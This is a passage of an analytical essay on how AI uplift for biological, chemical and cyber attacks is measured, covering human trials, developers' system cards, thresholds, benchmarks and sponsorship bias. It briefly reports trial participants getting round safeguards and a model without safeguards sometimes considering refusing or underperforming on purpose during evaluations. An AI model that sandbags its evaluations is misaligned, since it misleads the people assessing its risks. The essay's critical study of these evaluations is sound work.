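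The available AI models changed during both trials published in February. Hong's volunteers gained access to GPT-5 in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and 11% of participants used it. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6 by the time Hong's laboratory results appeared, six months after the last session. METR's post suggests running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, but according to the post, skilled staff are scarcer than money.

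The volunteers are also imperfect stand-ins for attackers. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and forbade them to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker might work for years and ask experts for help under a false pretext, but he would have to find premises and buy supplies, whereas the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory. These differences could make the measured uplift too low or too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

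The "novices" in these studies had different backgrounds, so a result for one group may not hold for another. Hong's volunteers included many biology students. Most of Zhang's written answers came from people with arts or social science backgrounds. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject for every domain except nuclear weapons.

Many volunteers used AI poorly. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an experiment might have helped a model to identify the problem. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. Heavier users weren't significantly more successful, but the interval is wide enough to include a substantial benefit. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that researchers often see people use AI less than expected and sometimes see them rely on it too much.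 Most practitioners interviewed for it thought that a study of what a model can do at its best should train participants or recruit people who already know how to use such tools.

Refusals make this harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues removed the safety classifiers, so their trial measured how useful the models were, not how useful the products on sale were. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards in place and report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting round them. But that figure comes from software that searched participants' written comments for signs of difficulty, and anyone who never mentioned safeguards was counted as having had no trouble with them. The same software detected refusals by a model in the comments of 22% of participants without AI, which casts doubt on its accuracy. When the team tested four models alone on the long virology problem, two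 refused most or all requests.

People in the control group can also cheat by using AI. If a share c of them use it as fully as the AI group does, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − c) times the true one. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI for study help, in at most a quarter of sessions. That is far too little use to hide a large effect, and leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged the use of models on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Their participants had little reason to cheat, since they earned no more for correct answers.

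Volunteers inevitably know whether they have AI. People who expect it to help may try harder, and those without it may give up sooner. In the laboratory, the internet group's belief that AI would have helped grew over the eight weeks, while the AI group's belief that it was helping declined.

### Novices or experts

Some biosecurity commentators object to the use of novices in these trials. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a model that can help with dangerous biology will probably help them first. By the time novices benefit measurably, people with partial training may have been benefiting for years. In that case, a company that waits for novice uplift before strengthening its safeguards would act too late.

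This objection has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists working on biological weapons, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory. But Aum's biological attacks failed, so expertise alone isn't enough, and it's unclear whether a chatbot would have supplied what the cult lacked.

The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a mass killing given the means. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. If AI raised each expert's chance of success by 30 percentage points, it would add 0.06 expected attacks. Raising each novice's chance by only 0.02 percentage points would add just as many. A trial with 153 people can't detect a change that small, so a null result for novices doesn't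 settle the dispute.

The calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to kill, and that an attack by either would do the same harm, though an expert might cause far more deaths. It also ignores everyone in between, such as a biology graduate who lacks one skill. AI could matter most for such people, because they can already do the rest of the work.

METR's post treats the laboratory trial as testing only whether a novice can use AI to do laboratory work he couldn't otherwise do. The post recommends starting pilot studies of expert uplift now, but predicts that they will be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work needs stricter oversight. Developers have tested biologists on written plans, which avoids some of these problems but doesn't test laboratory work.

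Experts also vary more than novices, since a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years' experience may have little in common. With around 100 experts, random assignment would balance the groups reasonably well. A smaller study could have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and compare each expert's two results. The researchers would then need pairs of tasks of nearly equal difficulty, and would have to keep what experts learned from AI in the first task from helping them in the second.

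## Developers' tests of their own models

A trial in which experts write plans takes only days, so an AI developer can run one before releasing a model. Developers also test their models on knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, they ask experts to try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. The developer then compares the results with a threshold in its own safety policy and decides which safeguards the model needs.

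Of these methods, only a trial with a comparison group measures uplift. A red-teamer has to guess how well they would have done without the model.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that more than a dozen experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a sign that a model may have reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons. For the higher CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel and far more destructive weapons, Anthropic looks for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts.

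The CB-1 rating does not directly measure whether a model meets the threshold, because advice that saves an expert time may be useless to someone with much less training. The ratings may also be too high, because several experts found the model most helpful on the subjects they knew least about. One of them warned that people may be worse at spotting its errors on those subjects.

### GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4

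OpenAI published an early trial of this kind in January 2024. It asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If each group of 50 was split evenly between the two conditions, an effect had to be about 0.8 standard deviations or larger for the study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the study had more participants than any of the Anthropic trials that followed.

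Anthropic ran its best-known trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it also introduced stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to the Future of Life Institute, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Vaccaro and colleagues noted that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those written without it.

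Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" in this trial was a score with Claude five times that of the internet-only group. Epoch AI pointed out that the internet-only group scored 25%, so a group with Claude would have needed 125%, which is impossible if the maximum was 100%. In the system card, Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores or explain why it chose a ratio of five.

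Anthropic introduced the safeguards even though the result was only half its threshold, because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. OpenAI made a similar decision in its system card *ChatGPT agent*, assigning the model its "High" level of biological capability without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. These labels therefore show that a company couldn't rule out a risk, but they don't measure uplift.

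Anthropic also ran a small laboratory study in 2024, described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. It took their performance as a hint that tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to put into words) might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. The larger Active Site trial, which Anthropic co-sponsored, supports that idea less, since few of its volunteers finished the tasks.

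### What 0.64 against 0.37 means

To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a complete protocol for producing a virus that is difficult to make but already described in the literature. They had 16 hours over three days. Twelve people used Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders scored each protocol out of 96 and checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

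The average score was reportedly 0.64 of full marks with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet. Anthropic put the scores in a chart, and the card's text does not state them. The first score is 1.73 times the second, and the difference is 27 percentage points, or about 26 of the 96 marks.

Neither number is a chance of success. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, and even the best had two, so none would have worked as written. The internet-only group produced no complete protocol either, so the trial found no uplift in the number of working protocols. But 12 failures out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, and an attacker could test a faulty protocol and correct it. Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect protocol would be difficult to carry out.

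The ratio is sensitive to who is in the comparison group. The chart also includes an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5, in which ten people used the model and 11 used only the internet, with a reported ratio of 1.97. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the card, gives the lowest average score in the chart as 0.27, for a control group, and the highest as 0.68, for Mythos Preview working alone. If no group scored above 0.68, a ratio of 1.97 means the control group in the Opus 4.5 trial scored at most 0.68 / 1.97 = 0.35. The 0.27 therefore probably belongs to that group, and the 0.37 to the control group in the newer trial.

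| Trial | Internet only | With model | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.53 (inferred) | 26 | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.37 | 0.64 | 27 | 1.73 |
| Mythos Preview against the older control group | 0.27 | 0.64 | 37 | 2.37 |

On these figures, people with the newer model wrote better protocols, but the ratio fell because the internet-only group also did better. The internet-only groups had only 11 and six people, so that difference may have been due to chance. The conditions also differed, since participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of three.

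Anthropic describes the advantage of Mythos Preview over the internet as significant, but the text includes no confidence interval or explanation of how people were assigned to groups. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups, the 95% interval for the 27-point difference would run from about 11 to 43 points. Counts of critical failures are noisy too. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5.

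### Trials without a comparison group

Later system cards report more ambitious exercises, but these often lack a control group working without the model. In a second trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic would have considered a single plan notable if graders judged it both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out. None met that standard. The result is useful evidence about the plans' quality, but the card describes no control group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

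Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user, reported moderate to high uplift at most stages of a similar exercise. All five plans had critical gaps. A chemistry trial did have a control group, but of three people, compared with seven who used the model. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or whether "significant" means statistically significant.

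The strongest evidence for CB-2 capabilities in the June card came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, three specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked with an AI expert. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic concluded that access to Mythos 5 had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. And since every team used the model, the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

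Graders estimated that the work the teams did in 16 hours would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 gave, for a similar measure, an estimate of only 15 days. The two estimates probably differ because the tasks do, not because the newer model is five times less helpful, so they are a poor way to track progress from one card to the next.

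The 5.2 trial also relied on participants' opinions about the baseline. In one scenario, 13 of 16 people said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. None of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

| Model tested | People | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Internet only | Small gains, not significant |
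| Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | Internet only | 2.5 times the marks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 with the model, 11 without | Internet only | Reportedly 1.97 times the marks |
| Mythos Preview, virus protocol | 12 with the model, 6 without | Internet only | Reportedly 1.73 times the marks, no working protocol |
| Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenario | 10 | Graders' judgement | No plan both uplifted and credible |
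| Mythos 5, catastrophic scenario | Five teams of three | Teams' own estimates | Moderate to high uplift, critical gaps in every plan |
| Mythos 5, chemistry | 7 with the model, 3 without | Internet only | "Significant uplift", no scores |
| Mythos 5.2 | 16 in each of two scenarios | Participants' and graders' estimates | Feasibility at most 3 out of 10 |

Anthropic's public statements can be firmer than these results. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company's assessments show that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor by giving him capabilities he couldn't find elsewhere. The June card supports a version of this claim, since Anthropic judged that the model could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon. But that was a judgement drawn from many kinds of evidence, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not been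 able to test the model's biological designs in a laboratory.

### Who sets the thresholds, and when

A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer sets it before seeing the result. Anthropic set some of its thresholds in advance. In its April card, it set 0.80 as a notable score on two long virology tasks, and in its June card it applied the same threshold to Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic also introduced new scoring measures for a different test because they separated recent models better, but it still applied its old benchmarks to the old measures.

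Anthropic changed the CB-2 threshold between April and June. In April, a model would cross it if it could "significantly help" groups such as expert teams with moderate resources to develop novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such people more productive. It said it had meant a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the wording. By June, a model had to be able to substitute for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

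The new wording is clearer and resembles language in an older version of Anthropic's policy, so the company didn't invent this interpretation for the new model. But it raised the threshold after models had met the literal wording, without needing any outsider's agreement. Anthropic judged Fable 5 to be just below the revised threshold but still restricted its help with advanced biology. In September, it also judged Mythos 5.1 to be just below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

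It is also unclear which results would change the verdict. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 seems low, but without a stated cutoff, readers can't tell whether a 5 would be enough to reach CB-2. Anthropic wrote in April that its judgements increasingly depended on subjective assessments because its models had outgrown many of its more objective tests.

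### Hacking tests without people

In cybersecurity, the cards mostly report what models can do alone. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports whether the model could break into each of a set of prepared systems within 30 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in 30 attempts 79% of the time. This is a fair measure if an attacker can practise on his own copy of a program, but less so if he is attacking a company's live network, where the company may notice the failed attempts.

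Anthropic's policy at the time had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, because the company doubted that a single cyberattack would cause harm on the scale the policy was written for. OpenAI does have one. *Path to Astra* defines a model's capabilities as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level.

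This threshold doesn't require a comparison with unaided attackers. That matters little for beginners, who could achieve almost nothing of the kind alone. But the uplift to a state intelligence service that already finds such flaws could be much smaller than the word "Critical" suggests, and may consist mainly of speed.

OpenAI notes that it first published its framework in December 2023, well before its models came close to these levels. That counts in its favour, but the date doesn't show when OpenAI wrote the current definition.

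### When a benchmark outruns the laboratory

Benchmarks are the most common test because they are the cheapest. In June 2025, Epoch AI found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the benchmarks with published methods were saturated, meaning that models scored close to full marks.

The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that Zhang and colleagues also used. The answers to its questions are hard to find online, and expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Mythos Preview scored 57% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, about two and a half times the experts' average.

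Models had already passed the experts' average on the benchmark by mid-2025, but in the Active Site trial that year, novices with leading models were no more likely than those without them to complete the core laboratory tasks. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can give a novice a virologist's help. A benchmark question includes the relevant details, often with an image, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out which details to mention.

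Epoch AI therefore takes a low score on these tests as a sign that a model probably adds little risk, but considers a high score ambiguous. It finds the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than the others because it covers practical knowledge. By contrast, one part of LAB-Bench, a general biology benchmark, asks models to find errors deliberately added to published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

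Benchmarks can also miss progress. Anthropic found Mythos 5 significantly more capable than Mythos Preview across its chemical and biological tests, yet the virology score barely changed. On one of the long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both its predecessor's 0.81 and the 0.80 mark. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that left out small steps that the grading scheme gave credit for, not to a real loss of ability. The explanation is plausible, but it would mean the score depends partly on how much a model writes.

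SecureBio, which developed the test, is now trying to measure whether a model "meaningfully" expands harmful capabilities, rather than whether it knows biology (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*).

### Criticism and the developers' replies

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) reviewed the early research and found it often speculative, with immature methods and too little transparency. It concluded that the available evidence didn't show an immediate risk from the models of the time. That conclusion is dated, because both the models and the results have changed. But the paper's standard of an explicit threat model and a rigorous way to test it still applies to trials with six people in the control group.

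Epoch AI found that developers' system cards disclosed so little about most of their unpublished tests that outsiders had to take the results on trust, although a company may have an incentive to test lightly or under-report what it finds. Four of the eight companies it examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biological testing. Meta's card for Llama 4 reportedly mentions a trial with novices but gives no figures. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's account of Gemini 3 Pro named tests without giving their results, and that Anthropic sometimes did the same.

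Developers reply that publishing everything would be dangerous. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document, and the company says it removed information that could help attackers, along with proprietary details and preliminary analyses. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep a bioweapons grading scheme secret, since the scheme effectively lists what a good plan needs, but a much weaker reason to omit the maximum score or a confidence interval. Epoch AI accepts that developers face real trade-offs, but doubts that fear of helping attackers explains all the gaps.

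Trials with people take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran its trials of Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 on earlier versions of the models. It expected the final versions to be about equally capable, but didn't compare the two versions of Mythos 5 directly. It also noticed that the version without safeguards sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks. Anthropic thought this too rare to affect its conclusions, but any refusal or deliberate underperformance would make the measured uplift too low.

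Developers can best defend their tests as grounds for caution. Anthropic concedes that written trials are imperfect proxies for real attacks, but argues that they make the risk plausible enough to justify safeguards. Epoch AI largely agreed. It didn't find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but thought Anthropic was right to adopt ASL-3 because nobody could rule the danger out. This defence works when a company tightens its safeguards, but not when it uses the same small trials to argue that a model falls below a threshold, because the uncertainty then weakens its case.

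*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 card, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but notes that this verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an outside organisation to check its chemical and biological findings before release, as it had for some other risks. SecureBio has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside assessor with access to the grading scheme and individual scores could confirm a result without publishing either.

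## What research on sponsorship bias predicts

Most published figures on AI and attackers come from organisations with a stake in the results. Security vendors sell protection against the attacks they count, and AI developers test models they want to release. Medical researchers have studied sponsorship bias, the systematic tendency of a study's results or conclusions to favour whoever paid for it. They have published hundreds of studies of industry's influence since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

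### Trials of drugs and medical devices

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has pooled many of these comparisons. Its 2012 review found that industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), as cited in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014). The 2017 update, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as others (1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The update includes the older papers, so the drop from 1.32 to 1.27 is only weak evidence that the bias has shrunk.

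A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of independent studies favoured a drug, about 76% of sponsored ones would. An older review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (Lexchin, Bero and colleagues, 2003), reports an odds ratio of 4.05, but odds ratios exaggerate differences between common outcomes. If 70% of independent studies were favourable, an odds ratio of 4.05 would mean that about 90% of sponsored ones were, which is 1.29 times the independent share.

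Individual studies vary widely around the average. Probst and colleagues list 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a significant link between industry funding and positive outcomes and six did not. In one sample of orthopaedic studies, 86% of the industry-funded ones were positive, compared with 24% of the rest. In trials on head and neck cancer, the industry-funded ones were positive less often than the rest (35% against 51%), though the difference could have been chance.

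Companies may fund better drugs, so a link between funding and positive results doesn't prove that the funding caused them. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found positive results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of others. The gap was 14 percentage points among trials that compared the treatment with another active one, and nine points among those that used a placebo or no treatment. Neither gap was statistically significant, but only 37 trials lacked industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

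*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that others funded. Across all the data, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial. This is the best evidence that sponsorship itself changes the published record, because the drugs being compared stay the same.

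A high share of favourable results is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 highly cited trials, of which 409 had some industry funding. Of those 409, 89% reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's treatment. But doctors probably cite successful treatments more often than failures, whoever paid for the trial, and the study has no equivalent figure for trials without industry funding. The comparison within the funded group is more informative. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding.

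### Sponsors with opposite interests

Research on diet drinks is closer to the situation with AI, because different industries want different answers. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews funded by makers of artificial sweeteners had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. All four reviews funded by their competitors in the sugar and water industries reached unfavourable conclusions.

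The ratio of 3 in 4 to 1 in 23 is 17.25, but its 95% interval runs from 2.34 to 127.29, and one more favourable independent review would have halved the ratio. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, because if funding made no difference, the four sweetener-funded reviews would get three or more of the four favourable results only about once in 190 times. The study is therefore good evidence that favourable results are linked to funding, but it gives a very imprecise estimate of how strong that link is.

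Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed the opposite of the usual pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) pooled 49 studies of whether statins reduce plaque build-up in arteries. The average benefit was 1.99 standard deviations in studies without industry funding and 0.73 in those with it.

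Krauth and colleagues suggest that a company's interest may change as a drug develops. Before human trials, a low estimate of the drug's benefit could save the company from spending money on a drug that will fail, while a high estimate in human trials helps to win approval. This is speculation, and it doesn't fit well with their finding that 95% of the industry-funded studies had conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 75% of the independent ones. A company trying to play down its drug would be unlikely to write such positive conclusions. The independent researchers may instead have overestimated the benefit, since academics also have a reason to publish striking results. Either way, an estimate isn't accurate just because no company funded it.

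### How a sponsor can shape results without fraud

A sponsor can influence the evidence by choosing the question. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funded research linking obesity to lack of exercise. The research may be sound, but it draws attention away from sugar. In work on AI uplift, a company that studies only novices may learn nothing about the experts its model helps most, and a vendor that surveys only victims leaves out the attacks that failed.

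The choice of comparator can also bias results. Lexchin and colleagues list unsuitable comparators among their explanations for sponsorship bias, and Oostrom found that drug companies tend to test their products against weaker competitors. The comparator in an uplift study is the baseline, and a developer that wants a low figure can measure uplift over last year's model instead of over a search engine.

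Researchers also choose what to measure and how strictly to judge it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a Twitter study of the notes that users add to misleading posts. The study measured how much less people shared a post after a note appeared, but most sharing happens before then, so the effect on total sharing was much smaller. They also accuse Meta's researchers of applying a looser standard to benefits than to harms. One internal study of well-being counted results as significant at P < 0.1. In a collaboration on the 2020 US election, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform had a P value of 0.015, but was not significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. The correction is good practice, so the complaint is about its absence from the studies of benefits.

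Selective publication may matter more than any of these choices. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, most of the sponsorship effect disappeared. The effect was also smaller among preregistered trials, and after leading medical journals began to require preregistration in 2005. Her method holds the comparator constant, though, so it can't show how much companies gain by choosing a weak one. Nobody knows how many uplift studies stay unpublished, but Paskov and colleagues came across three that probably will. Security can be a good reason to withhold a study, but withholding it still biases the published record if its results differ from the rest.

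A study's conclusions can also go beyond its results. Cochrane found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). Siegel and colleagues also went beyond their results when they wrote that AI "drives" ransomware attacks.

A sponsor can influence the evidence without influencing anyone's work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds only researchers who already hold views it likes and then leaves them alone. The researchers may all be honest and careful, but the grants help them publish more and win promotion, so their views become more prominent in the field.

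These mechanisms explain why ordinary quality checks rarely detect the problem. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to groups, followed them up or reported outcomes, and sponsored studies were more often adequately blinded. Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of research methods, and none rated industry-funded research as poorer. In Siena and colleagues' sample, trials funded only by industry were more likely than others to share their full protocols (92% against 72%), but only one of the 303 trials had made its data available.

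Checks of a study's methods assess how well a team carried out the study it published, not which studies it chose to run or publish. An uplift trial could have random assignment, graders who don't know which plans had AI help, and a correct confidence interval, and still mislead readers because its sponsor chose a baseline that suited its interests or withheld two similar trials.

### Who gains from a high or a low figure

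A drug company nearly always gains if a human trial makes its product look effective, but the incentives around estimates of AI uplift are less simple. The table lists plausible interests, not evidence of how any organisation has behaved.

| Who publishes or promotes the figure | What a high figure offers | What a low figure offers | Likely pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | Demand for protection, press coverage | Credibility with sceptical experts | High |
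| Developers of closed models | Proof of a capable model, a case for restricting open rivals, a reputation for candour | Faster release, cheaper safeguards, less legal exposure | Both ways |
| Developers of open models | Proof of a capable model | A case against limits on releasing models | Mostly low |
| Safety philanthropies and their grantees | Support for their cause, reasons for further grants | Freedom to move money to other risks | Mostly high |
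| Government agencies | Bigger budgets and powers for security bodies | Fewer obstacles for bodies that promote AI | Both ways |
| Critics with reputations at stake | Vindication for those who accuse companies of hiding dangers | Vindication for those who accuse companies of hype | Depends on the critic |

A high uplift estimate could do more harm to developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, than to developers of closed ones. A closed developer can respond by blocking dangerous requests, but an open developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a regulator decides that models above a certain level of uplift are too dangerous to release, the open developer may lose its product, while the closed developer only has to add safeguards.

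Whether a closed developer benefits from a high or low estimate may depend on the occasion. A low figure helps just before a release, while a high one may help in a debate about whether to restrict open models. Krauth and colleagues propose that drug companies' interests change in a similar way. Anthropic has publicly warned about uplift from Fable 5 and has also judged that the model falls just below the higher biological threshold. Both statements can be honest, but each suits Anthropic's interests in the setting where it was made.

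Some organisations belong in more than one row. Microsoft trains AI models and also sells security products, so it has reasons to describe attackers as dangerous and its own models as safe. Individual researchers have interests too. Someone who has spent a year on a trial will usually prefer a clear result in either direction to an inconclusive one.

Comparisons between the AI and tobacco industries can therefore mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in denying risks and delaying action. That incentive doesn't explain why Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 even though the trial result fell short of the company's threshold. Tobacco companies had nothing to gain from showing that cigarettes were especially dangerous, but evidence that a model is dangerous may help sell it, because a model that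 can help a biologist with a weapon can probably also help one with a vaccine.

Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would roughly halve the gap between a sponsored drug and the others in its trial, so doctors know which way to adjust and have some idea how far. For a security vendor's figure, the direction of the bias is fairly clear, but nobody has measured its size. For a closed developer's figure, even the direction is uncertain because the developer's incentives pull both ways, so a reader has more reason to widen the range of plausible values than to move the estimate up or down.

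### What security vendors leave out

The best evidence on security vendors concerns their choice of topics. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) collected 629 public reports on targeted attacks that commercial firms published between 2009 and 2018, along with 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed threats to civil society, such as attacks on journalists and activists, and only 22 (4%) focused on them. Eight of the commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although independent researchers had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

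Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives. Firms publish free reports partly to advertise paid intelligence and protection, which activists can rarely afford. Firms are more likely to report publicly on an attack if it involves a new technique, an important victim or a notorious attacker.

Nobody knows what share of all attacks target civil society, so the 13% doesn't prove neglect by itself. A case study of APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, provides a partial check. In one of the group's phishing campaigns, 21% of the targets belonged to civil society, the largest share after governments. Yet of the 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and only two gave it priority. The comparison isn't exact, since one figure is a share of targets and the other a share of reports, but a reader who relied on those reports would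 have had little reason to think that activists and journalists were among the group's main targets.

Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that independent centres have the opposite bias, towards civil society, and that counting topics can't establish why firms chose them. They also have an interest of their own, since one of them, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, the research group whose investigations provided all three case studies.

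If vendors prefer to report on new techniques, they will probably over-report attacks that involve AI. Suppose AI features in 10% of the attacks a firm investigates, and the firm publishes reports on half of those but only a tenth of the others. From 1,000 investigations, it would publish 50 reports on attacks with AI and 90 on attacks without it, so AI would feature in 36% of its reports, even if every report were accurate. Maschmeyer and colleagues' data end in 2018, before criminals had chatbots, so they support the idea that vendors report selectively but can't show how strongly this affects reporting on AI.

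### Industry ties in AI research

Researchers know a good deal about how common industry ties are in AI research, but much less about how they affect findings. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. At least one author had an industry affiliation on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They count every such paper as having a conflict of interest, whether or not the affiliation affected the work.

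Knowing how common these ties are doesn't tell us whether they affected the results. Bosten and Kleinberg also looked only at the affiliations printed on papers, so they would have missed an academic whose grant came from a company.

Disclosure is patchy even in writing about policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that an article calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was a vice president of AI research at Meta. The omission deprived readers of a reason to check the article's advice, though it doesn't make that advice wrong.

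Bak-Coleman and colleagues give many examples of technology companies burying or shaping research, but they chose them to illustrate their argument, so the examples can't show how often this happens. They also point out that technology companies control the data outsiders would need to test the companies' claims, much as if only oil companies held the records on how fossil fuels affect the climate. This point applies directly to AI.

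### The dispute over biorisk funding

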